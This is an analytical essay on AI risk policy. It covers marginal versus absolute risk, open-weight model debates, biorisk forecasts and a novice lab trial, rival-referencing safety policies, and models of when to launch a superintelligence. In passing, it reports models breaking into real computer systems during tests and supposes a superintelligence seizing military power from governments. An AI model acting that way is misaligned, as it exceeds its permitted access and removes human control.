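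Other proposals include an international regulator and a single worldwide project, modelled on the failed 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if these proposals don't. Neither country would have to stop its own work, and whichever finished first would be more likely to know how to control what it had built. But research on controlling AI can also make it more useful, so each government would have to decide which discoveries it could safely share with its rival.

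## What AI adds to dangers that already exist

AI companies release new models every few weeks, much faster than governments can negotiate treaties. People could start epidemics, break into computers and launch missiles before language models existed, so a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know how much that model would change those risks. It can't make this decision from an estimate of the total risk from AI.

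### A difference between two probabilities

As a formula, the marginal risk of an AI system is

P(harm with the system and existing tools) − P(harm with existing tools alone)

Researchers often report how much AI raises a risk as a ratio, usually called uplift, but ratios can mislead. Suppose one system raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in a million to 5 in a million, and another raises the chance of an equally bad disaster from 1% to 1.5%. The first system has the larger uplift (5 compared with 1.5), but the second adds 1,250 times as much risk.

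Marginal risk also depends on which existing tools the AI is compared with. A chatbot that explains how to repeat a published experiment might add a lot of risk compared with a library, a little compared with a search engine, and none compared with a rival's chatbot. Marginal risk can even be negative if a system helps people prevent a kind of harm more than it helps others cause it.

### The argument over open-weight models

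A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies publish them, which lets anyone run the model, adapt it, or remove its safeguards. A company can't take the weights back after publishing them.

Some researchers worried that open models could give people accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that this information was already on the internet, so the important question was what the models added. An earlier policy brief had recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

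Kapoor's group proposed a six-step analysis of the risk that open models add. For phishing emails, an analyst would ask who sends them, how much harm they already do, how well spam filters work, whether emails written by a model do more damage, how easily the filters could adapt, and which of these answers are guesses. Six of the seven misuse studies the group examined skipped or only partly completed some steps. Those six studies couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps didn't make them wrong.

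The analysis found that open models added little to the danger from software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such software and defenders could use it too. It also found that they added considerably to the danger from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt a model to depict a particular person and there was no good defence. The judgement about security flaws is now out of date. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

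The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) assessed open models by their marginal risk in a July 2024 report to the White House. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and greater than for the open models already available. Many organisations had urged the agency to make such comparisons, including Meta, which had published the weights of its own models.

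NTIA recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. It said in its report that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult," according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). This is partly because most research covers models that companies have already released, so evidence that would justify keeping a model's weights private might arrive only after the weights are public.

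More than two years later, most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A comparison made at release can also go out of date, because users may train the model further and weaken its safeguards. The framework therefore proposes new tests after significant changes, and the strictest checks for open models that are more capable than any closed one.

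### Forecasts of biological risk

This debate has centred on biological weapons, but in 2024 there was little good evidence about how much AI adds to the danger they pose. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as early-stage and often speculative. Two later studies tried to quantify the danger.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had acquired various abilities. The table gives the experts' medians.

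| Assumption | Chance in 2028 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The safeguards were keeping model weights private, better protecting models against users who try to trick them into helping, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the added risk. For comparison, a natural pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has roughly a 1–3% chance of starting each year, though COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people.

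Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, before the study was published. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that AI had already multiplied the risk by five.

There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. The experts gave a slightly higher risk for success on a written test than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the second sounds much more dangerous. This suggests they may not have judged each ability very precisely. The 0.3% also includes whatever progress the experts already expected by 2028, so it isn't an estimate for a world without AI.

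A later forecast is also hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. After o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar epidemic was in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% a fivefold increase would give. The two panels weren't the same, and the second may have expected safeguards to work, but the first panel's experts probably overestimated how much the test result would matter.

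### A trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and a novice may not notice when a model is wrong. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The others could use both, including the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some safety filters switched off.

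Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). This difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. More of its members also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A combined analysis of all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

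The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main tasks. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, such as turning most novices into competent virologists.

Participants didn't always use the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better training or more convenient software might have produced a larger effect. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

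By late 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The trial also did not cover people with laboratory training, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without language models and 27% with them, so most forecasters had overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help them. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

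They also said what they would believe if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without the models and 25% with them. The median risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success only slightly more than doubled the risk. That makes sense if most of the danger comes from laboratory accidents and from people who are already skilled. If novices accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, for example, making them five times as successful would give

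0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%

An uplift study measures one step on the way to a disaster, so estimating marginal risk from its result requires guessing about the other steps.

### Nuclear alarms, security flaws and vaccines

AI could also change the chance of nuclear war, even if no machine could ever launch a missile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two serious false alarms a year led to a 0.2% yearly risk of war. An AI system that filtered out one of the two would halve that risk. But if leaders trusted the remaining alarm more, and the chance that they would launch in response to it during a crisis rose from 2% to 5%, the risk (with a crisis still 5% of the time) would be

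1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% a year

More accurate warnings could make war more likely. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't prevent AI from influencing the information those humans receive, or from pressuring them to decide quickly by analysing an attack in seconds. It also doesn't cover AI outside the command system, such as software that finds submarines.

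AI can also reduce existing dangers. Software that finds security flaws lets a company fix its programs before criminals attack them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because they have better access to their own systems, but this assumes defenders have the best tools and invest in using them. A hospital with old computers may take months to install a fix, while an attacker can exploit the flaw the day it becomes public. In biology, AI could help spot an outbreak or design a vaccine, but people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

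A fair estimate of the risk AI adds should subtract the risk it removes. If a model raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.3 percentage points by helping attackers and lowered it by 0.5 points by improving disease surveillance, its marginal risk would be −0.2 points. Blocking the dangerous requests would reduce the risk further if it prevented most of the 0.3-point increase and preserved most of the 0.5-point reduction.

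### Five small additions

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and five developers release models one after another, each adding 0.1 percentage points to that chance. Each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the earlier ones. All five can truthfully call their additions small, but together they have raised the risk from 1% to 1.5%.

In a less obvious version, the five models are equally capable. Any one of them alone would raise the risk by 0.5 points, and the others would add nothing. Each developer can then correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the whole 0.5 points. This is a collective-action failure if the developers would all be better off without the extra danger, even after giving up their profits from the models.

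NTIA compares new models with open models that are already available, so its baseline can shift as more models are released. A sensible reason for this comparison is that banning a new model achieves little if people have already downloaded one just as dangerous. But NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a single date. If every developer compared its model with the tools available before the first release, the fifth developer would report an increase of 0.5 points instead of 0.1. A regulator needs both numbers, because the larger one measures how much worse the danger has become but exaggerates what the fifth developer could achieve by stopping.

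### Company policies that refer to rivals

In the version of its safety policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It abandoned that approach because of what it calls a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, they would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

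Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to justify going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

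The policy does promise delays in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will hold the model back until its own safeguards match theirs. The promise doesn't cover the case where some competitors are close behind and careless, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

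The policy sometimes uses a fixed baseline. To judge whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, it suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under that test, a rival's release in 2026 wouldn't make Anthropic's model look safer.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition has the same weakness as any moving baseline, because several adjustments could each pass the check and still add up to a large increase. The framework's criteria also include whether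 a risk is "net new", which requires comparing models with existing tools.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cautiously welcomes Anthropic's change. It argues that honesty about a company's limits is better than a promise the company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, a clause that Anthropic wrote in case its rivals were careless could help make them careless. Calling a rival's risk "unavoidable" hides this effect. If a developer's model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk directly, and its release pushes a rival into launching a model that adds another 0.1, the developer's decision has added 0.2 points.

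### Absolute limits

Regulators of some older technologies set limits that don't depend on what competitors do. American and European aviation regulators, for example, won't approve a design unless a failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, even if a rival's design is no safer.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that people living near a nuclear plant should have a risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. This goal also compares a risk with existing dangers, but the plant's owner can't change the baseline, and other reactors don't raise it.

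However, a limit on each plant's risk doesn't limit the total risk. American regulators also use a goal of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If all of the world's roughly 400 reactors only just met that goal, a core would be damaged somewhere about once every 25 years. A limit for AI would have to cover the whole industry, or become stricter as the number of developers grew.

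*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how AI companies could use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may be. Companies had usually used capability thresholds, which define unacceptable models by what they can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. The paper recommends using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test.

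Suppose a government decided that AI should add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. In the 2025 forecasts, the median expert estimated that an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus would add 0.95 points without the safeguards and 0.1 points with them. A company could then release such a model only if the safeguards were in place, and two of those safeguards would need new laws or the cooperation of other AI companies.

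The European Union has since adopted part of this idea. Companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the code leaves much of that decision to the companies, whereas aircraft makers don't choose their own safety targets.

The best argument for judging a company by its marginal risk is that an absolute limit can increase risk if only careful companies obey it. Suppose a company's model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and its customers would otherwise use a rival's model that adds 0.3. A limit of 0.05 that applied only to the first company would triple the added risk by sending its customers to the rival. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company can change when it can't influence the others.

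Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is a poor measure of whether the total risk is acceptable, because the total can rise to any level in small steps. An absolute limit on total risk addresses this problem. It also gives every company the same rule, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The limit has to apply to all relevant developers, which requires a regulator or an agreement between them. Until one exists, a company can reasonably use marginal risk to decide whether stopping alone would help, provided it also reports the total risk and supports a common limit.

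Absolute limits are hard to apply to AI because no one can test a system for long enough to measure very rare failures. Aircraft engineers can't test a plane for a billion hours either, but they can combine the known failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Copies of one AI model aren't independent, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one will probably work on all of them.

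Forecasts still vary too widely to provide a baseline. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for a human-caused epidemic ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the legal limit were 0.5% a year, at least a quarter of those forecasters would think the world had already passed it, and at least half would think it hadn't.

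## Whether danger from other sources is a reason to build AI sooner

Delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but in the meantime people remain exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. If those dangers are large enough, building a somewhat risky AI soon could be less dangerous than waiting for a safer one. A company can make a similar argument when it defends a risky model by pointing out that its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

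### The best moment to launch

In 2021 Binder published a simple model of this choice, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among the forerunners of his own. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly hazard λ of extinction from sources other than AI. Launching a superintelligence causes extinction with probability *q*. If the launch goes well, it ends every other extinction risk for good. Safety research lowers *q* by a fraction α each year. The chance that humanity reaches safety by launching after *t* years is

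P = exp(−λt) × (1 − *q*)

Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk of the launch at a rate of α*q*. But humanity may die out before a launch that would have gone well, and that loss grows at a rate of λ(1 − *q*). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives

*q* = λ/(α + λ)

If the launch is riskier than this, humanity should wait. The table assumes that α is 10% and that a launch today would have a 20% risk of failure and an 80% chance of success. That risk is about what Ord's figures imply for AI that outperforms people.

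| Yearly extinction hazard from other sources | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2% | 17% | 2 years | 80% |

A more dangerous world justifies an earlier launch in this model. At a hazard of 1% a year, a government that insisted on waiting 30 years would lower the chance of success to 73%, which is less than the chance if AI were launched today.

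Slow safety research also favours an earlier launch. If α were 1% instead of 10%, a hazard of 0.1% a year would justify a 9% risk. With no safety progress, the best choice would be to launch immediately, however dangerous the system, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, that could mean giving up an average of 1,000 more years of human existence for a 1% chance of permanent safety. The model gives those 1,000 years no value, so we shouldn't trust it in extreme cases like this.

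### Extinction and catastrophe need different numbers

A nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people is the wrong hazard to use for λ in this formula, because nearly all such catastrophes would leave survivors who could still build a superintelligence later. The nuclear experts' median forecast for such a catastrophe works out at 0.25% a year. Using that as λ, with α at 10%, would seem to justify a 2.4% risk of extinction from AI.

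Superforecasters' median forecasts imply that about one in 54 nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity would cause extinction. Applying that fraction to the experts' rate gives an extinction risk from nuclear war of about 0.005% a year and an acceptable AI risk of about 0.05%, some 50 times lower than without the adjustment. Even these figures are too high, because the experts' rate covers wars that kill 10 million people, and many of those would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

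Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. His risks from sources other than AI add up to 8.7% over a century, or 0.09% a year. With α at 10%, that hazard justifies a launch risk of 0.9%, so someone who accepted Ord's figures and started from a 20% risk should wait about 31 years. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.6% from everything except AI by 2100, which would justify a launch risk of less than 0.1%.

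### What one more year of waiting does

McAleese compared the risk that a one-year delay would remove with the risk it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on giving AI human goals would lower that risk by one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about 50 years.

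Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural dangers add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. If McAleese's guess about safety research is right, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Waiting would still be better if that guess were 100 times too optimistic. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much risk. Nuclear war and climate change are therefore weak reasons to build AI sooner, at least for someone who accepts Ord's estimates and cares mainly about existential catastrophe.

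Dangers from future technologies are a stronger reason to build AI sooner. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers into a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He treated each as a transition risk, so the order in which the technologies arrive matters. The total risk is 10% if AI comes first and removes the other dangers, but about 17% if AI comes after them.

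That comparison assumes AI is equally dangerous whether it is built sooner or later. If the extra time from waiting cut the risk from AI to about 2%, the two orders would be equally safe. McAleese warns that building AI sooner could cancel the benefit by leaving less time to make it safe.

Spread evenly over a century, the 8% adds about 0.08 percentage points a year, still only a twelfth of what he expects a year's research to remove. If the whole 8% fell within the next five years, each year of waiting would add 1.6 points, more than the research would remove. Anyone who cites future technology as a reason to hurry therefore needs to say when it will become dangerous.

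McAleese recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. Spare vaccine factories, for example, would make it safer to wait for AI.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom has argued for much of his career that preventing extinction should be a global priority. In his 2026 paper, however, he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, by which he mainly means old age.

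People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability *x*, it would still raise life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *b*₀ and *b*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The condition is then

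*x* < 1 − (*b*₀*m*₁)/(*b*₁*m*₀)

The 97% limit depends on people living very long lives. If the number of years people could expect rose only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the risk, calculated from the paper's formula, at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

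| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Quick progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest waits come in between.

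The results can change a lot with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. If people are also somewhat reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, the best choice is to wait about four years.

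Bostrom suggests reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the actual system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, which together nearly halve it. When his model includes safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

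### Why ordinary deaths dominate Bostrom's result

Bostrom's formula for the risk at which to launch is almost the same as Binder's:

*q* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + α)

The main difference is that Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5% where Binder uses the yearly hazard of human extinction. The acceptable risk is therefore 19% for Bostrom and only 1% in Binder's model with a hazard of 0.1%. Adding Ord's other existential risks to the death rate would raise Bostrom's limit by less than one percentage point. His argument would be almost as strong in a world without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so it offers little support for the claim that those dangers justify building AI sooner.

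Some ordinary deaths result from collective failures. Air pollution, for example, causes about one in eight deaths, but governments can reduce it without a superintelligence.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The model's rate is higher because it spreads the risk of death evenly over 40 years of remaining life, while most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying soon. If safety research cuts AI risk by 10% a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year lowers the highest acceptable AI risk from 19% to about 6%. That limit would rise as the people now alive grew older.

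Bostrom's approach, which he calls person-affecting, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, 8 billion deaths from old age are as bad as 8 billion deaths from AI if people lose the same number of good years. But people who die of old age leave children and grandchildren behind, whereas extinction prevents every later generation. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

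Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's model gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the launch risk is 19%. If people accepted a life expectancy one-tenth below the maximum for the sake of their descendants, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

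In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

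Bostrom argues that family concerns may roughly balance out, since some grandparents want a later AI launch for their grandchildren's sake and some grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this counts only relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope to have children in ten years have a reason to avoid extinction that his model leaves out.

Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a better moral view and is worth studying separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. They do, but that doesn't show that voters are indifferent to whether anyone lives after them. Governments also plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, for example.

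Another objection concerns the 97% limit. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Under his first model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, which almost everyone would consider monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the 97% limit alone cannot justify a launch.

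Critics also ask why people should need a superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting to build one. He calculates that if doctors could cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which may make the choice look more like one between AI and death than it is. He has replied that progress against ageing has been slow.

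Häggström also worries that Bostrom can disown the recommendation while readers act on it. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the paper in his newsletter under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Clark was summarising Bostrom's view, but his headline left out the condition that only existing people count.

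### Economic growth against extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. Suppose AI raises consumption by *g* for each year people use it, but each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. They should continue as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, a 1% yearly risk is worth taking, because it costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and people should stop immediately.

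As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop once *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as they get richer.

| γ | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
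| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth can improve a person's life only by a limited amount, so large risks of extinction aren't worth taking for money alone. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept more risk than rich people.

Jones and Bostrom both find that longer life could justify a much larger risk than wealth could. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. Jones says that halving death rates would raise the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*.

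Jones describes his figures for yearly extinction risk as "completely made up". In his simplest model, waiting can't make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model adds pauses and safety progress. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a programming error and found that a pause was the best choice in some of the cases he had studied.

Like Bostrom's argument, Jones's depends mainly on what people could gain from AI rather than on danger from other sources. Someone could accept it while thinking the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic was negligible.

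### If safe AI removes only some dangers

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends every other extinction risk. If it removes only a fraction *k* of the hazard, the rule becomes

*q* = *k*λ/(α + *k*λ)

If the hazard is 0.1% and α is 10%, removing only half of the hazard lowers the acceptable risk from 1% to about 0.5%. If AI makes the other dangers worse, they are not a reason to launch it.

AI could plausibly help with technical problems, such as designing vaccines or finding asteroids, but it is less clear that it could end conflicts between states. Russia and the United States already know how to dismantle warheads, but they don't trust each other enough to give them all up. A superintelligence might help them verify an agreement, but one that obeyed a single government might instead help that government win a war. A superintelligence could also prevent war by taking military power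 away from every government, but people would then depend completely on whoever or whatever controlled that power.

### What people do with the extra time

The models also assume that waiting makes AI safer at a known rate. If risk fell by 10% a year, a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in 2026, would remove about 1% of the remaining risk. It would remove about 13% if risk fell by 70% a year, the rate Bostrom's scenarios assume for the first months after a system is ready to launch. The same delay could therefore reduce risk much more at that stage than it would now.

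A delay could increase the risk. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computers keep improving until many small groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Bostrom writes that a badly designed pause could move the work to secret military projects or less careful countries, and that a pause that came too early could discredit those who warned of danger.

He prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up some of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But such a pause can be short if the lead is small. A government ban could last longer but might exempt the military. A worldwide ban with strong enforcement could prevent secret competition, but it could also give the enforcers too much power or make a temporary pause permanent.

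These are reasons to design a pause carefully. They don't all favour speed, because a hurried launch could also result in secrecy, military control or a dangerous concentration of power. To compare pausing with launching sooner, we would need to know how safety research would go in each case, and nobody has good estimates of that.

### A moving and uncertain baseline

In Binder's model, the acceptable launch risk is almost proportional to the hazard λ when λ is small. Ord's figures give a hazard about 11 times as high as the superforecasters' figures do, so the acceptable launch risk is also about 11 times as high. Most of the hazard in Ord's figures comes from engineered pandemics and future technologies, for which the evidence is weakest.

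The danger from other sources can also change during a pause. Bostrom expects that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them at first, for example by helping people make biological weapons. That would shorten the best pause. But if companies can cite the danger created by their existing AI as a reason to build more advanced AI sooner, each dangerous release strengthens the case for the next. Someone deciding whether to start building these systems should compare the result with a world in which nobody builds them.

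People can also lower λ directly. With α at 10%, halving a hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 0.5% and justifies waiting about seven years longer. An international vaccine programme or a reliable communication link between nuclear-armed governments would help whether or not AI turned out to be safe. Other dangers are a reason to build AI sooner only to the extent that people can't reduce them more safely in other ways.

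### When poor cooperation causes both dangers

The formulas treat λ and α as separate, but poor relations between states can make both worse. McAleese points out that war, or competition for resources in a warmer world, could make countries less willing to cooperate on AI. A hostile world would then have more danger from other sources and slower safety research.

The table shows what happens in two invented worlds, each starting with a 20% risk from AI.

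| | Cooperative world | Hostile world |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard from other sources | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Yearly reduction in AI risk | 15% | 3% |
| Risk at which to launch | 0.3% | 14% |
| Best wait | 27 years | 11 years |
| Chance of reaching safety | 98% | 81% |

In the hostile world, choosing the best launch date raises the chance of success only from 80% to 81%, while moving to the cooperative world raises it to 98%. Even a 10% chance of moving to the cooperative world would therefore be worth more than choosing the perfect launch date. Someone who took the hostile world as given would leave out this option and conclude that humanity should accept a 14% risk of extinction from AI.

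The hostility that seems to justify a fast launch would also make the launch more dangerous. Developers who hurried because they feared one another might share less safety research and so lower α further.

### Whose danger sets the date

No single authority chooses a launch date for humanity. Binder noticed that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk than is best for everyone. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, but one government sees a 1% yearly chance that war will destroy it. With α at 10%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to 1%, but the government would launch at 9%.

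If the AI risk starts at 20%, the government would launch after about eight years instead of 30, and humanity's chance of reaching safety would fall from 96% to 90%. If several governments could launch, the most frightened one might decide the date for all of them.

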